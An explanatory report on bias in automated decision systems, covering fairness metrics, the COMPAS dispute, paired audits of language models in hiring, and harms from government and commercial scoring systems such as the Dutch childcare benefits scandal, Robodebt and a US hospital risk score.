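# Bias in automated decisions: the evidence that it matters more, and the case for auditing language models

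## What are machine bias and a bias audit?

Machine bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the purpose of the decision, in how an automated decision system treats or affects groups of people. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to price loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care and public agencies to look for fraud. A program that ranks two hundred applications for a nursing post, so that a recruiter reads only the top twenty, is an automated decision system even though a person does the hiring. A bias audit is a structured test of whether such a system treats or affects groups differently.

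Much depends on what counts as "justifying" a difference. Lending software is working properly if it rejects people with a record of unpaid debts, even if one town has more such people than another, but not if it rejects everyone from that town whatever their record. Most real cases lie somewhere between, and people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether the difference is bias.

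Most of the terms used to discuss machine bias come from anti-discrimination law. A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. An employer may reject a driver for having no licence, for example, but not for being Catholic. In employment, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, sex, national origin and religion (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*), and other statutes add age and disability. A proxy is an input that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one. In a segregated city, for instance, a lender can often guess an applicant's race from their postcode.

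Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A tenant-screening program would do this if it took ten points off every applicant over sixty. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. For example, requiring office clerks to be able to lift forty kilograms would exclude far more women than men, even though the job does not involve lifting such weights.

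### How bias gets in

Sometimes a person writes the bias down as a rule. In the 1980s researchers turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. The act treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all of hers, and the program correctly reproduced this unequal treatment. An auditor who can read the rules will find this sort of bias quickly.

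Proxies are harder to find, and removing the protected characteristic does not remove them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and its 137-item questionnaire does not include race. But Tim Brennan, a co-founder of its developer, Northpointe, told Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, that it is difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because removing them reduces accuracy. The company, which now trades as equivant, later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of the 137 items are not used in the risk score. That leaves fewer possible proxies, but Northpointe had told the reporters that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job. Such facts carry information about both future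 arrests and race, so removing them loses both.

Unrepresentative data are a problem because software that learns from past cases learns best about the groups that appear in them most often. Most criminal defendants are men, including 4,997 of the 6,172 in one of the samples in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to *Machine Bias*. A single score for both sexes will therefore tend to fit men better. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so the rating overstated the women's risk. ProPublica did not trace the cause, but a score fitted mainly to men would produce this pattern. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county ProPublica studied did not use it.

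A developer can also choose the wrong thing to predict. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but arrest records show only whom the police caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, software that predicts arrests will rate that group as more dangerous than it is. The predictions will still look accurate to an auditor who checks them against the same arrest records.

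The last route is feedback, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Suppose Northside and Southside have the same amount of crime, but last year's records show 60 arrests in Northside and 40 in Southside because police patrolled Northside more heavily. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests sends 60 percent of the officers back to Northside. About 60 percent of new arrests then happen in Northside, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. If the software instead sends every officer to whichever district had more arrests, the police will soon have no record of crime in Southside.

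### The impact ratio

The most common measure of unequal results is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its members who are selected) divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a company's screening software selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for interview. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The company would have needed to select at least 48 women to reach 0.80. A lower ratio does not by itself make the procedure unlawful, because the employer may still show that the procedure is job-related and that the business needs it.

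The ratio does not show why the rates differ. If the job requires a welding certificate, and 60 of the men hold one but only 42 of the women do, the software may have made no mistakes. A ratio of 1.00 can also hide bias if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. The ratio depends on the pass mark too. If the company lowered it until 90 men and 81 women were selected, the ratio would rise to 0.90 without any change in scores. With few applicants, the ratio is close to noise. If six of ten men and four of ten women are selected, it is 0.67, a clear failure, but selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83, a pass.

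The rule may not last in the United States. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the federal government, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces anti-discrimination law at work, that the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The objection, as the Justice Department summarised it, is that employers who face liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent come under pressure to discriminate by race to equalise the outcomes. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not change the statute, which prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact and applies to AI hiring tools as to any other selection procedure,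 according to the National Law Review. The law on disparate impact may also change, because a case on disparate-impact liability is on its way to the Supreme Court, as Law360's *Employment Authority* reported the same month.

### The COMPAS dispute

The impact ratio does not measure whether decisions were correct. When outcomes are known, an auditor can instead compare error rates between groups. The best-known dispute about machine bias began with such a comparison.

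In 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, from a street near Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools the summer before, and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. Angwin and colleagues opened their article with this pair, but any imperfect score will produce such reversals. They based their case on thousands of other defendants, whose scores they obtained from Broward County through a public records request.

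COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's reporters counted 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk, then looked up who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. They had the full two-year record for 7,214 people. Among Black defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23.5 percent (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants whom COMPAS had rated as low risk, was 28.0 percent for Black defendants and 47.7 percent for white defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar prior records and similar later conduct.

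Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that bias should be judged by how often the label was right. Among defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher risk, 63 percent of those who were Black and 59 percent of those who were white reoffended. The company argued that a test cannot be biased if its label tells a judge about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. It accused the reporters of ignoring the base rate, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, likewise concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positives. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that a stricter cut-off widened the racial gap.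 When they counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled higher risk.

Both sides had their sums broadly right. Chouldechova showed why with a formula that follows from the definitions. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct. The correctly labelled people make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and the wrongly labelled people a share (1 − *p*)FPR. The PPV fixes the proportion between wrong labels and right ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives:

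FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates, false negative rates or both must differ. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so the first factor was about 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. The conflict is easier to see with invented numbers.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's error rates |
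|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% | 32 of 80 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

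In the two middle columns, the "high risk" label is right 60 percent of the time for both groups, but among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be labeled high risk as those in Group B. In the right-hand column, both groups have the same error rates, but the label means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in one group and a 27 percent chance in the other.

The same conflict appears when a tool gives probabilities instead of labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group about 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend. People who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups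 have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. If *p* is a group's base rate, *x* is the average score of those who reoffend and *y* is the average score of those who do not, calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. This rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). When *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The only exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Even for the conditions to nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the proof also covers human decision-makers.

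The choice is therefore between two reasonable demands, calibration and equal error rates. Without calibration, a judge would have reason to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants, which a score should not encourage. When error rates are unequal, the tool misjudges harmless members of one group more often, through no fault of their own. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* quotes the computer scientist Nathan Srebro as saying that this group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The label was then right for 69 percent of Black defendants and still 59 percent of white ones. But this requires a different cut-off for each race, and a rule that openly sets one is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment.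 A remedy for unequal effects can thus conflict with the ban on unequal treatment, and that conflict is also central to the current legal dispute over the hiring guidelines.

The formula links the error rates to one another but does not fix their size, and a more accurate tool could make fewer mistakes about everybody, so the formula does not prove that COMPAS was fair. COMPAS was not very accurate. Given two defendants, one of whom reoffended sooner, it ranked them correctly about 64 percent of the time. ProPublica's 45 percent figure does not prove bias either, because the formula also applies within a group of defendants of similar age and record if their base rates still differ by race. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had assembled their data, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2. Correcting it lowers the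 share of labels that proved right, the measure Northpointe preferred, but barely changes the error rates on which the reporters relied. A more serious doubt is whether arrests are a fair record of crime. If they are not, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing, and both sides judged COMPAS against distorted data.

Little changed in practice. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. Wisconsin's Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, as Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in the Washington Post (2016).

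### Language models

COMPAS does one job with a fixed list of inputs. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers written instructions, and the same model can draft letters and rank job applicants. The user gives it a prompt, which consists of the instructions and any documents they concern. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a screening tool from little more than a prompt. The prompt contained a job description, an applicant's résumé, a transcript of the applicant's interview answers, and a request for a written summary and ratings from 1 to 5. Older hiring software has to learn from applicants whom people have already rated, but a language model will rate applicants for a job it was never trained to assess.

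Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, and in doing so it picks up associations in that text, such as those between names and occupations. Post-training, a later stage that many developers call alignment, teaches it to follow instructions and norms. Gaebler and colleagues describe this stage as key to avoiding the overt discrimination of raw models, but say it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A model may therefore be biased against the groups that usually face discrimination or in their favor, and an auditor has to test for both.

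### Two ways to audit

An outcome audit compares a system's real results across groups. The auditor collects the decisions, sorts people by sex or race, and calculates selection rates and impact ratios, or error rates if there are records of how things turned out. The ProPublica investigation was an outcome audit, and New York City's law on hiring software requires the simpler version, without error rates. The method measures what happened to real people, however the system reached its decisions. The auditor needs access to the decisions and to each person's group, which outsiders seldom have, and the results don't show whether the groups differed in ways that matter for the job.

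A paired audit, also called a correspondence audit, removes that doubt by making the applicants identical except for their names. Suppose an auditor writes a résumé for a bookkeeping job, with six years at a timber merchant, an accounting diploma and a four-month gap in 2023, and makes two copies, one for Daniel Novak and one for Danielle Novak. The auditor submits them separately with the same prompt, and the model rates Daniel 4 out of 5 and Danielle 3. A single pair proves nothing, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But if Daniel scores higher on average over several hundred résumés, the name must be the cause, because nothing else differs. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for at least fifty years.

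Gaebler and colleagues ran both designs on 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district that, as far as they knew, did not use such software itself. They first calculated impact ratios for ratings by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When only the top rating counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. With a pass mark of 4 the order reversed, and with a pass mark of 3 there was hardly any difference. The estimates were imprecise, and they could not distinguish a model that favoured a group from a group with stronger candidates. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar signs. They also checked that the models could recognise the intended group, and in most cases the models did so more than 90 percent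 of the time. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones, and the minority versions generally scored moderately higher than the white ones. Because the experiments tested only models, they show that these changes could affect a rating, but not that any school had hired the wrong teacher.

A paired audit can also miss bias. A model might delete names and pronouns before it reads an application, then mark people down for living in certain postcodes. Two applications that differed only in the name, such as Daniel and Danielle, would always get the same score, yet an outcome audit could show one group losing out badly. For this reason Gaebler and colleagues call the paired design a typically conservative measure of disparate impact. It is better suited to detecting disparate treatment, provided the model responds to the sign the auditor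 changes, though a first name can suggest age or social class as well as race or sex.

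## What harm have biased government systems done?

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute could not agree on whether the software was biased, but the Dutch government has conceded that there was bias in the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities scored parents partly by whether they were Dutch, and they wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. However, software caused only part of the harm, and most published figures cover the whole scandal.

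### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The model used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children in a family, to estimate how likely an application was to contain mistakes, and it adjusted its own scoring as results came in. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Among applicants who matched the same other indicators, foreigners were more likely to be checked than Dutch citizens.

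The finance minister later said the office had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found. Like arrest records, those checks covered only people officials had chosen to examine. The minister conceded that the indicator lacked a proper, objective justification.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected for a check and asked them for more evidence, but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fee, could be enough for officials to treat someone as a fraudster. They then demanded large sums back, immediately and in full. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and some marriages ended. Staff who handled a flagged application could not see what had produced its score.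 The authorities also had to show that fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to recover money whether or not an accusation was correct.

Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings would have hurt any parent under investigation, Dutch or foreign, but the nationality indicator affected which parents were investigated.

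The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its inquiry after a tip-off in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020. Its decision to fine the minister, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), identified three unlawful uses of nationality. The benefits office had kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file without needing them, scored applicants by whether they were Dutch, and looked up applicants' nationality when it investigated organised fraud. The authority also found the last two uses discriminatory, because the office had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality. The minister accepted the findings and was fined €2.75 million.

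Press accounts often blur these findings together. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still held the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting an allowance. But the model counted people as foreign only if they had no Dutch nationality, so a second nationality did not trigger the indicator. Dual nationals faced a different risk, because officials investigating organised fraud usually asked for second nationalities too. The data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, went further than its later decision, and the news agency AP (2020) quoted him as saying that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner".

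The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. In April 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) fined the tax office another €3.7 million, its largest fine at the time, over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years (AP, 2022).

### How many families, and what they have received

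By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The 43,753 may include parents whom biased software did not harm, because one ground for recognition is that officials treated a parent with prejudice, for example by stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case or by refusing it over the slightest irregularity. A Dutch parent whom the model never flagged can qualify on that ground, so the total doesn't show how many parents the nationality indicator singled out.

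The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of compensation, rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly not answered a letter. Palmen wrote that the postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Only a complete reassessment of every case could settle the matter, and Palmen has ruled that out because it would delay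 payments and put parents through more uncertainty.

A recognised parent gets back what the office wrongly reclaimed, plus 25 percent of that amount and €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. For example, a parent who wrongly lost €10,000 and whose problem lasted eight years would be due €20,500 (€10,000 + €2,500 + €8,000), which the minimum raises to €30,000. About 60 percent of victims received exactly the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. By the end of 2025 these payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, according to official answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The state has also cancelled public debts and paid off arrears on private ones. Families that used every scheme received an average of about €117,500 in money and support, according to answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

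That average excludes further losses, such as lost income or a forced house sale, which parents must claim separately. Palmen reported more than 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and expected about 26,000. The committee that originally handled them would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September the main foundation on one of these routes was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents can do little to speed up the process. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

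Children were harmed too. The government had promised to review every case in which the authorities took a victim's child into care, but the review will not go ahead for now (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children and could have foreseen that years of repayment demands on their mother would harm them (van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026). The following week, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

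### Scoring welfare claimants

Like the Dutch tax authorities, Rotterdam scored people who claim public money. From 2017 until 2021, the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model after public records requests and months of negotiation, so its reporters could change a claimant's characteristics and see how the score changed. They found that the score rose if the claimant was a woman, was young, had children or spoke poor Dutch, which is a proxy for migrant background.

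Rotterdam's model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. For people it flagged, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of all support. The experiment showed how the model scored people, but not how many lost money because of the bias. In 2021, the city's court of audit warned that the system could produce biased results, and Rotterdam suspended it that year.

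The evidence from Sweden concerns real outcomes. The Social Insurance Agency uses a model to score parents who claim benefits for staying at home with a sick child, and sends some of them to investigators. In 2024 the same newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed records of more than 6,000 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked some of them at random, which let the reporters estimate how common errors were among people the model would not have flagged. The model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees more often than others. The government's social insurance inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency disputed its analysis.

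Amnesty has called for an immediate stop to the Swedish system. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, told Computer Weekly that the authorities had been so opaque about how the system worked that it was hard to tell which of the EU AI Act's risk categories applied to it.

Nolan also worked on a study of Denmark, where one model uses a claimant's nationality to look for people who have moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Fortune (2024) reported that about 90 percent of the cases opened because of this model did not involve fraud. The model is therefore usually wrong about the people it flags, but this figure doesn't establish whether it is wrong more often about some nationalities than others. The stronger objection is that Denmark uses nationality as an input at all, as the Dutch tax authorities did.

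New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then decides. In an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, the department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model referred for investigation, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported it that December.

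The department judged it reasonable to keep using the model, mainly because a person makes the final decision. But it had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It also withheld details of which groups fared worse, so outsiders know that the model treated groups unequally but not by how much. The human decision is only a partial safeguard, because a claimant whom the model wrongly flags may still wait longer for money needed for food or rent. By November 2026 the department had also run a limited live test of a model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review.

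Amsterdam tried harder than any of these agencies to build a fair system. Its "Smart Check" scored welfare applications to decide which needed investigation. The city left out nationality, gender and postcode and limited the model to 15 inputs. When staff tested the first version on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people with migrant backgrounds more often than others. They reduced the gap on the old data by changing how much weight each past case carried in training.

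In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applicants to investigators than caseworkers had, without being clearly better at finding problems. The city dropped the project that November. Reporters for MIT Technology Review, who had access to the city's tests and staff, described the episode in 2025.

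A model corrected for bias on past cases can still be biased in use, because new applicants differ from old ones. If Amsterdam had relied on its first round of tests, it would have deployed a biased system believing it had removed the bias. The pilot revealed the problem before the city expanded the system, and the poor results made it easier to stop.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether to pursue one of them. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop, after the software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred image of the thief. They held him for about 30 hours. Detroit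 settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Nearly all were Black. In each case the police had skipped some basic step, such as checking an alibi or comparing other evidence. Reporters have found more cases since. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described and whose phone records placed him miles away.

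These counts are minimums, since police forces often do not disclose that a search led to an arrest. The counts also cannot prove that the software was biased, because if police search for Black suspects more often, even software with equal error rates will lead to more wrongful arrests of Black people. Controlled tests can separate these explanations, because the tester knows who is in each photograph. *Gender Shades*, an audit of face analysis products, found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

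The most striking official figures come from Britain, where the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the software that police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search returned a false match when the person was not in the database. At one of the lower settings, the results were:

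| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At this setting, a Black woman who was not in the database had about a one in ten chance of being falsely matched. The average for Black people greatly understates this risk, because the rate for Black men was far lower.

The disparity depends largely on the software's setting for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Police chiefs ordered a stricter setting after learning of the disparity, then reversed the order when forces complained that they were losing leads. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent, according to documents the Guardian obtained. The forces therefore knew how the looser setting affected Black and Asian people and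 accepted it to get more leads. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it said had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, uses different software, so the figures above do not apply to it. When the laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023, it found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the force used, but more false alerts for Black people at looser settings.

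### Mass error and bias between groups

A system can do enormous harm without being biased against any group. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The records showed each person's annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would count her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and send her a debt notice unless she could prove otherwise.

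In 2021, when the Federal Court approved a settlement, it found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

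Robodebt affected far more people than the Dutch compensation scheme has recognised as victims, but its main fault was an arithmetical rule that was wrong for anyone with an uneven income. It could have passed an audit that compared error rates by race or sex, even as it issued false debts to hundreds of thousands of people. A bias audit therefore cannot replace the simpler check of whether a system's decisions are correct.

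South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost nothing. The social security agency automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. One test was whether any money had entered the account, so a loan or money held for a relative could count as income. New rules in 2022 made applications online-only and often made the software's decision final. The number of recipients then fell to 5.6 million, from 16 million at the start, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Because several rules changed at once, we can't tell from the fall how many refusals were wrong.

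The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, they argued that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 percent of the time and that the agency rejected 99 percent of appeals. These figures are the applicants' claims, not court findings. But if the 33 percent figure is even roughly right, the appeals were not correcting the mistakes.

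Counting a loan as income is an error that can affect any applicant, whereas requiring everyone to apply online disadvantages people without a phone, internet access or digital skills. They may never reach the software, and an audit of its decisions would miss them because they would not appear in its records.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the right to equality. The government appealed. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the treasury warned at the hearing on 25 August 2026 that extending the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether the existing kiosks and other help were enough for people who could not apply online. The court reserved its judgment.

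## What harm have biased commercial systems done?

The evidence about commercial systems is patchier than the evidence about the Dutch benefits office, because a company that sells scoring software can usually keep its workings secret. The benefits office had to open its files to a regulator and answer to parliament. Researchers have measured bias in a tool that hospitals use and in the way Facebook delivers job adverts. A tutoring company, a tenant-screening company and a student lender have paid to settle claims of bias, so no court ruled on whether the claims were true. The largest hiring case, a lawsuit against the software company Workday, began in 2023 and has not reached a trial.

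### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools, which newspapers later identified as a product of the health company Optum. They had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outside auditors almost never get all of these together.

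At the hospital the researchers studied, the tool gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The tool did not use race. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients in the rest of the top 45 percent.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If the score measured medical need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, which matters because a count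 of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

The researchers next compared costs and found almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. The tool's makers had trained it to predict spending, and it did so about equally well for both groups. An auditor who checked the scores only against spending would have passed the tool, much as Northpointe passed COMPAS.

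Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so spending understated how sick they were. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Other research has found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every few months and costs $9,000 a year, while the other cannot get away from work and costs $7,200. A tool that predicts spending correctly will rank the first patient higher, though both need the same help.

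The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the tool was passing over. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient was sicker, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

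The second figure is an ideal, because the simulation sorted patients by illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, and a real tool would not have that data. The researchers therefore also trained three new tools on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients each tool placed in the top 3 percent.

| Outcome the tool predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
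|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but made the tool worse at finding expensive patients. Even an insurer that wants the programme to cut costs would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. Predicting avoidable costs also raised the share of Black patients.

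Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

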